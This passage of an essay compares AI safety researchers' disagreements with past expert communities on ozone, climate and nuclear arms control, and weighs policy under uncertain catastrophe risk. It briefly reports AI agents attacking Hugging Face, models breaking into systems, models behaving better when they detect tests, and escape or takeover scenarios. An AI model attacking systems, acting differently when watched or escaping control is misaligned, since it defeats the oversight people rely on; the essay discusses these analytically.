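The community's membership makes this explanation partly circular. UCLouvain's chart of Haas's community, *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer*, includes Rowland, Molina and Farman, but also Benedick, the chief American negotiator, and his superior at the State Department, John Negroponte. If Benedick belonged to the community, its influence on the American position is unsurprising. An analyst who counted sympathetic officials as AI safety researchers would find the researchers influential for the same reason.

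Grundmann (2002), in *Transnational Policy Networks and the Role of Advocacy Scientists*, doubts that there was a community until quite late. In the early 1980s there were six separate official assessments of the ozone layer, and companies often pointed out the differences between them. Robert Watson, an atmospheric scientist at NASA, worked to replace them with one international report, which appeared in 1986. Until then, Grundmann argues, the pressure came from a few scientists who campaigned in public. Many colleagues considered Rowland an extremist. James Lovelock, an early opponent of regulation, told Grundmann that Rowland had "barnstormed" the country, and that the public and politicians would probably never have taken the issue seriously otherwise.

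The political scientist Karen Litfin made a deeper objection in her 1994 book *Ozone Discourses*. She argued that agreed knowledge didn't drive the treaty, because people with different interests could interpret the same knowledge differently. *Science backs the politically correct*, India Environment Portal's review of the book, summarises her view as one in which knowledge and power influence each other, and framing and interpretation are central. She gave a large role to knowledge brokers, people in policymaking positions who translate research for decision-makers.

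The history has good examples of what she meant. The models could be off by a factor of two, and industry took this as a reason to wait. Cicerone told Congress that the problem could be twice as big as predicted just as easily as half as big. The word "hole" was also a frame. Until then people had spoken of a gradual thinning, which sounds much less urgent.

Litfin's objection is strongest for the years before 1988, when scientists disagreed about the measurements and officials acted anyway. But the brokers needed scientific findings to frame. Everyone at Montreal could use the same reaction cycle and compare the same forecasts, and Benedick, himself a broker, considered a common body of data and analysis the precondition for a deal. He also insisted that his delegation never exaggerate the science, so that opponents couldn't use an overstatement against it. We can't tell from a single case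 whether shared chemistry or skilled brokers alone would have produced a treaty.

### Ozone and AI compared

| | Ozone in 1987 | AI safety in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | A reaction cycle that chemists could test step by step | Several threat models, which researchers can test only in part and on weaker systems |
| Quantity to monitor | Chlorine and ozone, in standard units | Capability, on competing scales; no agreed measure of misalignment |
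| Rival explanation | Rising air, which predicted different gases in the hole | Faulty test conditions, which often predict the same behaviour as bad goals |
| Producers | Few, with DuPont the largest | Few at the frontier, with others months behind |
| Substitutes | Feasible once regulation created a market | Narrower AI for some uses |

The biggest difference between the two cases is the mechanism of harm. Chlorine reacts with ozone in the same way whoever releases it, whereas AI-enabled human takeover and gradual disempowerment depend on people's choices, which researchers cannot measure in a laboratory in advance. Misaligned takeover is closer to the ozone case because researchers can study how training shapes a model's behaviour. But they still disagree about what training does, so they have no equivalent of the reaction rates that the ozone modellers refined.

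AI safety has more numbers to monitor than it may seem. Perplexity, task length and broad capability indexes all track how strong models are becoming, and a regulator could limit any of them. But they correspond to the amount of CFCs released, not the loss of ozone. Ozone modellers could estimate how much ozone a given release would destroy, and once scientists understood the ozone hole, they could say that chlorine in the stratosphere had to return to about two parts per billion. Nobody has a comparable way to estimate how much danger a given level of AI capability creates.

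Producers have acted fairly similarly in the two cases. An American alliance of about 500 companies that made or used CFCs accepted international controls in September 1986, before formal negotiations began, and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have proposed limits on their own industry. DuPont's change of position led other producers to change theirs. An American AI company that slowed down alone would have less effect, since competitors could catch up within months.

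DuPont also stood to gain from selling alternatives to CFCs. The head of its CFC division spoke in 1988 of a "billion-pound market" for them, as Dialogue Earth reports. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, argues that ozone depletion lent itself to a technological solution more than most environmental problems, which gave companies a central role. The substitutes weren't ready in 1987. Litfin called this a chicken-and-egg problem, because there could be no substitutes without regulation, and many people thought there could be no regulation without substitutes. The lack of a safe alternative to advanced AI today is therefore not a conclusive objection to limits. But a replacement for CFCs only had to do a specific job, such as cooling a refrigerator or cleaning a circuit board. Superintelligence would be valuable because it could do almost anything, so narrower AI would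 replace it only for customers who didn't want that generality.

### What could play the part of the ozone hole

The discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985 caused alarm but didn't show who was right about its cause, and research flights tested the rival explanations in 1987. AI has arguably had its alarms already, but the field lacks an equivalent of the flights. For example, the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was one of Amodei's reasons for wanting a slowdown, so it affected policy before anyone had fully explained it, as the hole did.

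Observed misbehaviour hasn't settled the dispute, partly because the rival explanations rarely predict different things. A model that breaks into a real system may have acquired a bad goal, or it may have carried out a badly specified task in an environment that its testers misconfigured. Researchers usually choose between these explanations after the break-in. The ozone flights were persuasive because the chlorine and circulation theories had already made different predictions about gases that nobody had yet measured in the hole.

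Researchers could do something similar with AI. If misconfiguration causes the misbehaviour, correcting the setup should mostly eliminate it. If training has produced a lasting goal, the misbehaviour should reappear in unrelated tasks whenever it would serve that goal, and perhaps more often when the model has no sign that anyone is watching. Each side would have to write down beforehand how often it expected the misbehaviour to occur and what result would change its mind.

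The Antarctic scientists could measure chlorine monoxide from an aircraft without changing how much of it there was, but an AI model may behave better if it recognises that it is being tested. Even a well-designed test would have this problem. To rule it out, researchers would need tests that models can't distinguish from real use, or a reliable way to read a model's goals from its internal workings.

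The result might also persuade only one side. Finding little chlorine monoxide in the ozone hole would have badly damaged the chlorine explanation. In AI, repeated and well-explained attempts by a model to escape control would worry most optimists, but good behaviour would do much less to reassure people like Yudkowsky, who worry about stronger systems. The ozone case gives them some support. According to Benedick, chlorine over Antarctica had more than tripled from its natural level without any visible effect on ozone, and the collapse began only when it passed two parts per billion. A long safe record below that threshold would have been misleading. However, chemists could later explain the threshold, while pessimists about AI have yet to say at what level of capability they expect good behaviour to end, so no test on a weaker model can yet count against them.

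It also matters who sees the evidence. Jerry Mahlman, who had proposed that air movement caused the ozone hole, worked on the Trends Panel's chapter about it with Michael McElroy and Susan Solomon, who worked on the chemistry (Hartmann, Watson and colleagues, *Observations and Theories Related to Antarctic Ozone Changes*). When the British government stopped funding the Antarctic mission that had found the hole, American chemical manufacturers paid for it because they wanted the question resolved either way. The companies that build advanced AI own the best evidence about it and keep much of that evidence private. A decisive observation inside one company would convince the people allowed to see it, but rivals would have to take their word for it.

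## How climate scientists and nuclear arms controllers influenced policy while divided

Climate scientists and nuclear strategists are closer precedents for a divided field such as AI safety than ozone scientists, who settled the cause of the Antarctic hole within three years of its discovery. Climate scientists have disagreed for more than four decades about how much warming a given amount of carbon dioxide will cause, and nuclear strategists have never been able to check their theories against a nuclear war. Both groups still helped to bring about international treaties.

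### The cause of the warming and its size

By the mid-1980s, scientific conferences had produced strong statements of agreement about climate change, but many people thought such a political problem needed more, according to Pearce and Mahony (2023). In 1988 two UN bodies set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose scientists review the published research every few years. They assess separately whether humans are causing the warming and how much warming there will be.

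To identify a cause, which is called attribution, researchers work out the pattern of change each possible cause would produce and compare these patterns with measurements. A brighter sun, for instance, would warm both the stratosphere and the air below it, whereas extra carbon dioxide warms the lower air and cools most of the stratosphere. An explanation succeeds if it fits the measurements and its plausible rivals don't. The Antarctic flights tested the theories about ozone in the same way.

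The usual measure of size is equilibrium climate sensitivity, the warming that would eventually follow a doubling of the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. Basic physics gives a little over 1 °C. Feedbacks then amplify this, mainly because warmer air holds more water vapour, itself a greenhouse gas. If feedbacks supply a fraction $f$ of the final warming, and doubled carbon dioxide alone would cause about 1.2 °C, then:

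$$\text{sensitivity} \approx \frac{1.2\ ^\circ\mathrm{C}}{1-f}$$

A feedback fraction of 20% gives 1.5 °C of warming, 60% gives 3 °C and 73% gives about 4.5 °C, so when feedbacks are strong, a small error in estimating them greatly changes the predicted warming. Most of the uncertainty comes from clouds. More low cloud would reflect sunlight and cool the planet, while higher cloud tops would trap heat, and modellers find the balance hard to calculate.

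The panel's confidence about the cause has grown much faster than its precision about the size.

| Assessment | Human cause of the warming | Range for sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Charney report, 1979 | Not assessed | 1.5–4.5 °C |
| IPCC, 1990 | Little observational evidence yet | 1.5–4.5 °C |
| IPCC, 1995 | The balance of evidence suggests a discernible human influence | 1.5–4.5 °C |
| IPCC, 2001 | Greenhouse gases likely (at least 66%) caused most of the recent warming | 1.5–4.5 °C |
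| IPCC, 2007 | Very likely (at least 90%) | 2–4.5 °C |
| IPCC, 2013 | Extremely likely (at least 95%) that human influence was the dominant cause | 1.5–4.5 °C |
| IPCC, 2021 | Unequivocal that humans have warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land | 2.5–4 °C |

The Charney report, from the US National Academy of Sciences, relied on physical intuition and two early climate models (Hausfather 2018, *How scientists estimate 'climate sensitivity'*). In 2013 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change became more certain that humans were responsible for warming, but widened its range for climate sensitivity because estimates from temperature records were lower than those from models and the distant past.

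The 2021 wording on attribution is a slightly smaller advance than it looks. Carbon Brief's *IPCC* calls the change from "extremely likely" to "unequivocal" perhaps the most prominent one between the 2013 and 2021 reports. But the 2013 statement was that humans were the dominant cause of warming, and the 2021 statement is only that humans have warmed the planet, which is easier to be sure of. The estimates in *Summary for Policymakers*, by Allan, Arias and colleagues, still imply that humans caused roughly all of the warming. They put human-caused warming by the 2010s at 1.07 °C, with a likely range of 0.8–1.3 °C, and the contribution of the sun and volcanoes at no more than about 0.1 °C either way.

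Governments acted long before the science reached this point. They signed the UN climate convention in 1992, when the panel had reported little direct evidence of human influence. According to IPCC (2007), the cautious 1995 report was a key input to the talks that produced the 1997 Kyoto Protocol. *The Construction of Global Warming* calls the speed of the early diplomatic response remarkable, but attributes it partly to the North American heat wave and drought of 1988. NASA's James Hansen told Congress that year that he was 99% sure warming had begun, far more confidence than the panel would express for more than a decade.

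Greater certainty did not bring faster progress. Governments failed to agree on a binding treaty in Copenhagen in 2009, even though the panel was by then at least 90% sure of the cause of warming. Jasanoff's *Cosmopolitan Knowledge* treats this as a puzzle, because people had long assumed that scientific agreement would make political action easier. But by 2009 governments were arguing mostly about who should pay, and better evidence about the cause could not settle that question.

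### Counting the climate consensus

Several teams have tried to measure how widely scientists accept that humans are causing climate change. In 2004 the historian of science Naomi Oreskes reported on 928 abstracts from 1993–2003 that matched the phrase "global climate change". About three-quarters accepted the human cause explicitly or implicitly, the rest took no position, and none disagreed.

In 2013 John Cook and colleagues published a much larger study of 11,944 abstracts from 1991–2011. Volunteers rated whether each abstract endorsed the view that humans are causing global warming.

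| Position taken in the abstract | Share |
|---|---|
| Endorsed it | 32.6% |
| None | 66.4% |
| Rejected it | 0.7% |
| Uncertain | 0.3% |

The famous figure of 97% is the share of abstracts endorsing a human cause of global warming among those that took a position. About two-thirds took none, so the team also asked authors to rate their own papers. About 1,200 of them rated 2,142 papers, classing only about 36% as taking no position and 97% of the rest as endorsing a human cause. Only a minority of the authors contacted replied, but the agreement between the two methods suggests that there were few doubters among those whose abstracts took no position.

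A 2021 study by Mark Lynas and colleagues found only four sceptical papers in a random sample of 3,000 from 2012–2020. It reported a consensus of more than 99%, partly because the team counted papers that took no position as part of the consensus. In 2009, Peter Doran and Maggie Kendall Zimmerman surveyed earth scientists. Of the 3,146 who replied, 82% considered human activity a significant factor in changing temperatures, as did 75 of the 77 who specialised in climate and published mostly on it.

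All these studies measured agreement that humans are causing global warming. Two scientists in the 97% could estimate climate sensitivity at 2 °C and 4.5 °C respectively and disagree about every climate policy. In *Beyond counting climate consensus*, Pearce, Grundmann and colleagues argue that repeatedly trying to reinforce such minimal claims distracts from more urgent questions about values, policy and public engagement. This is a fair criticism of the strategy, but it assumes that the minimal claim is already secure. Counting agreement would be more useful in a field that had not yet established its minimal claim.

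### A range that held experts together

The estimated range for climate sensitivity stayed at 1.5–4.5 °C from 1979 until 2007, while climate models changed greatly. In a 1998 paper in *Social Studies of Science*, Jeroen van der Sluijs and three colleagues argued that its stability up to then had partly social causes. They called the range an "anchoring device" that helped modellers, other scientists and policymakers work together.

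Climate modellers originally used sensitivity, the amount a model warms when its carbon dioxide is doubled, to compare models. Lahn explains in *Boundary Objects* that when modellers had to report to policymakers, this number became shorthand for how serious climate change would be. In 1995 the panel's chairman, Bert Bolin, presented the range of sensitivity estimates to governments at the first conference of the parties to the climate convention. Demand from policymakers then encouraged scientists to treat sensitivity as a property of the real climate and to measure it as precisely as possible.

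The models available in 1990 gave anything from 1.9 to 5.2 °C, but the panel judged that this did not justify changing the accepted range. Scientists instead absorbed new results by reinterpreting what the range covered. Van der Sluijs and his colleagues thought this flexibility let people with different needs keep using the same range.

The climate scientist Andrew Dessler has a less sociological explanation. He told Hausfather that the Charney panel's range was "way, way too small" for what scientists knew in 1979. Later researchers learned much more about the climate, but also about how uncertain they should be, and the effects on the range roughly cancelled out. These accounts are compatible, because if the first range was too narrow, scientists needed some reason to keep it while the evidence was still weak, and the convenience of a shared number would be one.

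In 2020, a team led by Steven Sherwood narrowed the likely range to 2.6–4.1 °C by combining evidence from physical processes, temperature records and the distant past. Leaving out any one kind of evidence widened it only to 2.3–4.5 °C. The panel narrowed its own range a year later. Judgement still mattered. According to Undorf (2022), Sherwood's team described some of its choices as "unavoidably subjective". But scientists who only wanted to avoid conflict would have had no reason to change the old range.

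A shared estimate also has drawbacks. Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2007), in *The Limits of Consensus*, warned that the panel's central estimates become fixed in policymakers' minds and draw attention away from extreme outcomes. Van der Sluijs (2010) argued that the search for consensus had left scientific and political dissent with too little attention and had hindered a full political debate in the Netherlands. The first warning matters for people concerned with AI catastrophe, because extreme outcomes are the ones they want governments to consider.

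### Which climate dispute AI safety resembles

Climate scientists who disagree about sensitivity accept the same mechanism but differ over how large its effect is. Some of the disagreement among AI safety researchers could have the same form, but their risk estimates run from 5% to 95%, a far wider spread than the threefold range in climate science. Evidence has excluded neither end of the AI range, whereas climate scientists are now virtually certain that sensitivity exceeds 1.5 °C.

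The dispute over how hard alignment is looks more like the dispute in about 1990 over whether humans were warming the climate. Theory predicted a human influence, but measurements could not yet separate it from natural variation. Likewise, when a model misbehaves, AI researchers cannot yet tell whether the cause is bad goals or faulty test conditions. Climate scientists settled their dispute partly by waiting until the warming was too large for natural causes to explain. AI safety researchers may not have decades to wait, and their measurements could become less reliable as models get better at recognising tests.

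Climate scientists in 1990 also had a better-established scientific basis for their claims than AI safety researchers do. Physicists had known since the nineteenth century that carbon dioxide absorbs heat radiation, and anyone with the right equipment could confirm it. The argument that almost any goal gives an AI reason to seek power is the nearest equivalent in AI safety, and its critics include people who helped develop it.

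Climate science and AI safety differ most in whether their researchers agree on a remedy. Hausfather reports that a climate sensitivity as low as about 2 °C would give the world only about another decade to reach net-zero emissions, so the same policy makes sense across the whole range of estimates. Climate scientists at either end agree that lower emissions mean less warming. AI safety researchers do not agree on what would reduce the danger, which makes their disagreement about its size matter much more. Some expect a treaty to reduce it, while others trust company safeguards or a national lead.

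P(doom) seems less suited to the role that climate sensitivity played. Climate modellers began with a defined experiment that anyone could run on any model, and they offered policymakers one range, while AI safety researchers have offered dozens of personal estimates. The two terms are alike in that different groups use them to mean different things. Engineers, funders and journalists already use P(doom) this way, and loose meaning did not stop sensitivity from being useful.

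### Deterrence as a joint problem

Nuclear arms controllers were trying to prevent a war between nuclear-armed countries, which had never happened. The United States had bombed two Japanese cities in 1945, but Japan had no nuclear weapons.

In theory, such countries deter each other because neither can attack without suffering a devastating reply. Strategists in the late 1950s worried about what would happen if a surprise attack could destroy most of the other side's weapons on the ground. In a crisis, each government might then attack out of fear that the other was about to. If a country has $N$ missiles, an attacker destroys a fraction $k$ of them, and the attacker's defences stop a fraction $d$ of the rest, the reply consists of:

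$$R = N \times (1-k) \times (1-d)$$

Suppose a country needs 100 missiles to get through to deter an attack. If it has 1,000 and would lose 80% of them in a surprise attack, it can still reply with 200. If its rival then builds a defence that stops 60% of those, only 80 get through and deterrence fails. To restore deterrence, the country must build up to 1,250 missiles or be ready to fire before it loses them.

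Nuclear arms controllers reached conclusions that many people found perverse. A system that protects cities can make war more likely, and each side is safer if the other side's missiles can survive an attack. These conclusions led to the central idea of arms control, that two enemies have a common interest in stable deterrence and can manage it together without trusting each other or giving up their weapons. People who reason this way focus on the same key variables, such as how many weapons survive and who gains by striking first, so they nearly pass Haas's test for experts who use formal models.

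### From a summer study to the 1972 treaty

Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, argued that an American epistemic community developed these ideas, that the US government selected them as its basis for negotiation, and that they then spread to the Soviet Union. He stressed that the community was national, whereas most studies of the time looked for international networks.

Arms control took shape as a field around 1960. In the summer of 1960, the American Academy of Arts and Sciences ran a study of arms control near Boston, and academics at Harvard and MIT started a regular seminar on it. The academy's journal, *Daedalus*, devoted its autumn issue to the subject. Three influential books came out in 1961: an anthology edited by the mathematician Donald Brennan, Hedley Bull's *The Control of the Arms Race*, and Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin's *Strategy and Arms Control*.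 Schelling, an economist, had already written about how opponents can restrain each other by signals and example.

Members soon moved into government. This was institutionalisation, the last step in Haas's chain. Jerome Wiesner of MIT became President Kennedy's science adviser in 1961, the year Congress created the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. Analysts from RAND, a research institute with close links to the air force, joined the Pentagon under the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, and Halperin joined a few years later. Henry Kissinger, who had belonged to the Harvard and MIT circle, became President Nixon's national security adviser in 1969.

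Others tried to persuade their Soviet counterparts that missile defences would speed up the arms race. Scientists from both sides had met since 1957 at the Pugwash conferences, which were private meetings on nuclear dangers. The Americans Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann made the argument at the 1964 conference in India. The Soviet scientists were mostly unpersuaded, but a smaller study group under the Harvard biochemist Paul Doty continued the discussion. When the defence secretary made the same argument to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at a summit in 1967, Kosygin was indignant at the suggestion that a country should not defend its people.

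Formal talks began in November 1969. In May 1972 the two governments signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which allowed each side two defensive sites with up to 100 interceptors each. Because 200 interceptors could do little against thousands of warheads, by signing, both countries agreed to stay vulnerable, as the theory recommended.

Adler set his account against structural realism, which explains what states do mainly by the distribution of power among them. A realist could reasonably reply that by 1972 the Soviet Union had roughly caught up in long-range missiles, defences were expensive and might not have worked, and the US Senate had approved an American system in 1969 only on a tied vote. Both governments could have dropped missile defence to save money. These reasons explain less well why they wrote their restraint into a treaty meant to preserve each other's ability to retaliate.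 The experts probably mattered more to the form of the agreement than to the two governments' willingness to make one.

The arms controllers did not determine policy either. Three months after the 1967 summit, the American defence secretary explained why missile defences were dangerous, then announced a limited one anyway because of political pressure.

### Factions inside, rivals outside

Adler's most useful finding for AI safety is that the arms control community was made up of several factions. They had common ground against outside rivals but disagreed about much else, which led Adler to ask how much coherence an epistemic community needs.

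Members argued about how many weapons deterrence required. Some thought a small force that could destroy cities was enough, while others wanted one that could also hit enemy missiles. Schelling saw promise in informal restraint, while colleagues put more faith in treaties. They even disagreed about missile defence. Brennan came to support it, attacked the 1972 treaty, and popularised the abbreviation MAD, for mutual assured destruction, to ridicule the policy. Albert Wohlstetter, the RAND strategist who had done most to publicise the danger of surprise attack, defended Nixon's missile defence plan in 1969.

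The arms control community's main achievement was a treaty that one of its founders opposed. This is good evidence that experts can influence policy without all agreeing on it. The community's members did agree that surprise attack was the central danger, that weapon design affected this danger, and that the Soviet Union was a possible partner in reducing it. These shared beliefs were more specific than a wish to avoid nuclear war.

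Many experts rejected at least one of these beliefs. The chemist Linus Pauling and the British politician Philip Noel-Baker, both winners of the Nobel Peace Prize, wanted to abolish nuclear weapons and feared that arms control would make them respectable. The physicist Edward Teller and the political scientist Robert Strausz-Hupé thought the United States should seek superiority, because they did not believe Soviet leaders wanted stability.

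Campaigners for a halt to AI, supporters of responsible scaling and advocates of a national lead occupy roughly the same three positions today. Whether experts appear to form a united community depends largely on where an analyst draws its boundary. Adler could find a community because he excluded both Pauling's side and Teller's side. People who call AI safety researchers an epistemic community usually include all three groups and find it badly divided. Adler would have found much the same division if he had counted everyone who worked professionally on preventing nuclear war.

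Someone could therefore apply Adler's method to AI and look for a community among, say, the people who design conditional safeguards. This would partly repeat the problem with the Keynesians, who agree about causes by definition. Adler's case isn't trivial because his group also had its own seminars, books and career paths, so it could be identified by more than its conclusions.

### Authority over an event nobody had seen

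The arms controllers influenced governments even though the catastrophe they studied had never occurred. AI safety researchers often hear that they cannot be experts for the same reason. Adler argued that, in the absence of nuclear war, leaders drew their expectations about it from the experts' causal theories and abstract models. The lack of experience made politicians more dependent on theory, and the theories' scientific and technical form helped make them acceptable.

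Although the arms controllers influenced policy, nobody knows how far their theory of stable deterrence was right. No nuclear war followed the treaty, but none had followed the missile build-up of the 1960s either. Haas's definition of an epistemic community doesn't require the theory to have been right.

The arms controllers also had advantages that AI safety researchers lack. They did not have to persuade any president that nuclear war was possible. Engineers had tested the weapons hundreds of times and could calculate what one would do to a city, so the arms controllers' theoretical disputes were about how frightened leaders would behave. AI safety researchers disagree about how people will behave and also about how the technology will behave, since its most dangerous form does not exist yet.

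### Military AI and the limits of the analogy

Maas (2019), in *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence?*, drew three lessons from nuclear weapons for controlling military AI. First, institutions that turn norms into rules can slow the spread of a weapon. Second, organised epistemic communities can help bring about arms control. Third, many military uses of AI will remain vulnerable to "normal accidents", the failures that complex, tightly connected systems produce even when everyone does their job. He therefore concluded that promises of "meaningful human control" are largely inadequate.

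The history supports the lesson about experts as a claim about what is possible, but it does not show how often such communities succeed. Maas was also writing about weapons, where governments are the customers and can agree to limit what they buy. He acknowledged key differences between nuclear weapons and AI, and those differences are greater when the danger is a commercial system that escapes its developer's control.

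In *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 briefing from the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, Eoin McNamara weighs the objections to comparing AI with nuclear weapons. Governments own and closely guard nuclear weapons, whereas private companies lead in AI and much of what they make is fairly easy to copy. AI experts also have closer ties to commercial interests than nuclear scientists on government programmes did, and McNamara warns that large sums of money might compromise some of them. Other experts see little hard evidence that AI threatens human existence and think the comparison distracts from more realistic failures.

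Funding distinguishes AI safety researchers from nuclear strategists less than it seems to. Many of the strategists depended on the air force or the Pentagon, which had budgets to defend, and they still produced an argument against buying a major weapons system. Ownership of the technology is a more serious difference. Once Wiesner and the RAND analysts had persuaded a few officials, those officials could change what the United States built. An AI researcher who persuades the same number of officials must still wait for them to regulate companies that have lobbyists and foreign competitors.

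Eoin McNamara nonetheless thinks the parallel has value, and he points to experts who raised informed doubts about America's voluntary AI guidelines. He credits them with contributing to President Biden's 2023 executive order. Biden's successor rescinded that order. A treaty is harder to undo, though the United States did leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002.

Limits on AI training would also be harder to verify. The treaty relied on each side's ability to count the other's missile sites and large radars by satellite. Satellites can find a large data centre, but they can't show whether the chips inside are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions.

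The same kind of network did not always succeed with nuclear weapons either. *Hard Problems, Soft Answers* studied the joint US-Russian programmes of the 1990s, which had support from scientists and strategists like those Adler described. Many eventually faltered, and observers have often blamed high politics and changing national interests.

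## Whether agreement that catastrophe is plausible is enough to influence policy

Climate scientists and arms controllers influenced governments while disagreeing about a great deal, but most agreed on what would reduce the danger. AI safety researchers agree on little more than the claim that AI could cause a catastrophe. That might be enough for a government to act, just as homeowners buy fire insurance without knowing how a fire would start.

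### When a measure is worth its cost

Suppose a catastrophe has probability $p$ and would cause a loss $L$. A measure that removes a share $s$ of the risk reduces the expected loss by $p \times s \times L$, so it is worth its cost $c$ if:

$$p \times s > \frac{c}{L}$$

Suppose a policy would reduce the risk of catastrophe by a tenth. If it costs 0.1% of the loss a catastrophe would cause, it is worth adopting whenever the risk is above 1%. No respondent to the February 2026 survey of summit attendees gave an estimate below 5%, so all of them could support it. If the policy costs 4% of the loss, the risk must be above 40% to justify it, and respondents disagree about whether the risk is that high.

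| Cost, as a share of the loss | Risk above which the measure is worthwhile | Summit respondents above that level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | All |
| 1% | 10% | At least three-quarters |
| 4% | 40% | Between a quarter and a half |

(These estimates cover every cause, not only AI.) Disagreement about the size of the risk therefore leaves cheap measures untouched and blocks costly ones.

Many measures count as cheap compared with the possible loss. The economist Charles Jones (2025) notes in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* that American policymakers value a life at around $10 million, about 180 times the average American's annual consumption. If everyone died, 0.1% of the loss would be $10,000 a person, or more than $3 trillion for the United States. Testing models and securing their weights would cost a tiny fraction of that. At 4%, the figure would be $400,000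 a person, or roughly seven years' consumption. Few measures could cost that much, except perhaps an indefinite halt that gave up most of the benefits advanced AI might bring.

Jones takes the Covid-19 pandemic as a rough benchmark. The United States gave up economic activity worth about 4% of GDP to address a mortality risk of about 0.3%, though he doubts anyone would call that amount optimal. In his model of AI, the baseline risk of extinction over the next decade is 1%, and spending could remove half of it. The optimal spending is then 15.8% of GDP a year, or 8.3% if the risk is 0.5%. Both risks are lower than any estimate from the summit, and the calculation gives no weight to future generations.

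Refusing to build the technology at all is a harder case. *The Economics of p(doom)* calculates how much risk of immediate extinction a planner acting for humanity would accept in return for AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people. It assumes that such AI would make the economy grow by 30% a year. If extra wealth soon adds little to people's welfare, the planner should refuse any risk above 0.28%. If each doubling of consumption is worth as much as the one before, the planner could accept a risk of about 45%. Every summit respondent put the risk above 0.28%, but they disagreed about whether it was above 45%. Two people with the same risk estimate could therefore disagree about a halt because they value prosperity differently.

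Under a principle of international law in the 1992 Rio Declaration, scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against irreversible damage. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a legal paper, distinguishes this standard from cost-benefit analysis, because a government has to choose the least costly means to its end but does not have to show that the benefits exceed the costs. The paper also reports the opposing view of the scholar McGinnis, who sees an "overwhelming case" against regulating AI for existential risks now, because regulation would obstruct progress that brings extraordinary benefits. Someone could accept that catastrophe is plausible and still make that objection.

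It has less force against rules that only require companies to disclose what they are doing. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that such rules often have no substantial downside, and gives the example of requiring companies to register a system with the government if developing it takes more than a set amount of money or computing power. Rules that forbid companies to deploy certain models would need careful cost-benefit analysis.

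### One rule, several reasons

People can also support the same rule for different reasons. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein called this an incompletely theorised agreement in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (1994). For example, people can all vote for a law protecting endangered species, some because they think humans have duties to nature, others because the species keep ecosystems stable, and others because an obscure plant might yield a medicine. *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (Sunstein, 1995) describes how judges who disagree about an abstract principle move to something more particular, such as who should win the case.

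He contrasted this with the philosopher John Rawls's interest in people who agree on abstract principles but disagree about particulars. The one-sentence statement on extinction is closer to Rawls's case, because its signers agree on a general priority but disagree about what follows from it, much as people who agree that murder is wrong disagree about abortion. Legislators sometimes write laws this way, requiring regulation to be "feasible" or "reasonable" and leaving an agency to work out what that means. Such an agreement can put a subject on the agenda, but somebody else then has to make the policy.

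A rule that outsiders must test the strongest models before release would be an incompletely theorised agreement of the more useful kind. Researchers could support it for different reasons without having to persuade each other. Those who fear misaligned takeover would want the testers to look for hidden goals, while those who fear misuse would want them to find out whether the model can help design a weapon.

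Stix and Maas brought the idea to AI policy in *Bridging the Gap* (2021). They wanted researchers who study present harms and those who study long-term risks to cooperate on selected projects, such as limits on military AI and norms for publishing research that others could misuse. They thought such an agreement suits matters that need urgent action but involve disputes unlikely to be resolved soon. The dispute over how hard alignment is seems unlikely to be resolved soon, and most of the field would say that alignment needs urgent action.

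Stix and Maas also drew on earlier technologies. Nanotechnology researchers quarrelled publicly in 2003, which left the public with a caricature of the field. By contrast, biologists met at Asilomar, California, in 1975 and set shared standards for work on recombinant DNA. These cases illustrate the value of a united front more than they establish it, since Stix and Maas assumed that united communities have more influence. They credited the arms controllers with strong consensus on concrete policy goals, although a founder of that field attacked the 1972 treaty.

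A similar agreement has since formed between people with opposed forecasts. Lifland and two colleagues expect AI to transform the world radically within a decade, while Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan expect gradual change. The five published their shared views in Asterisk as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Kapoor et al. (2025) support openness from developers, independent audits and better government tracking of AI, among other measures. They would also stop AI from controlling critical systems on its own or improving itself without monitoring. That last measure could be expensive for the leading companies, so the agreement goes beyond trivial steps, though it doesn't extend to a halt. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, that people can stay in control of AI without "drastic policy interventions".

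Stix and Maas saw three weaknesses in such agreements. They can break down suddenly, because the parties never worked out where their agreement ends. For example, everyone might support a safety test until a model fails it and some want to abandon the model while others want to retrain it. An early agreement can also cut short a debate that would have led both sides to a better policy. Finally, a carelessly worded agreement may be as vague as "responsible AI development", which hides the disagreement without producing any action.

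### When a remedy for one danger worsens another

How much a measure reduces AI risk depends on the threat model. Suppose a government moves all the most advanced AI work into one closely guarded project. Better security and oversight reduce the risk of misaligned takeover by a fifth, but the project gives whoever controls it enormous power, so the risk of AI-enabled human takeover rises by three-tenths. Two advisers who both put the total risk at 20% could disagree about whether the project lowers it, because they divide that risk differently between the two threats.

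| | Misaligned takeover, before and after | Human takeover, before and after | Total, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| First adviser | 15% → 12% | 5% → 6.5% | 20% → 18.5% |
| Second adviser | 5% → 4% | 15% → 19.5% | 20% → 23.5% |

The advisers agree on how likely a catastrophe is and on how the project would affect each danger. The first should still support the project if its cost is low enough, but the second should oppose it even if it is free. The calculation in favour of thin consensus relies on the assumption that $s$ is positive, and for the second adviser it is negative.

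Researchers who agree that catastrophe is plausible can still disagree about proposals to prevent it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that neither concentrated nor widely shared access to powerful AI is automatically safe, because the result depends on accountability and on who actually holds power. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) finds that alignment itself carries a risk, since an AGI that obeys people would give some of them more power than anyone can plausibly be trusted with. Even ordinary improvements can divide researchers. According to *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, people who fear a takeover may not welcome a model that makes fewer factual errors unless it comes with specific countermeasures, because greater competence is part of what they fear.

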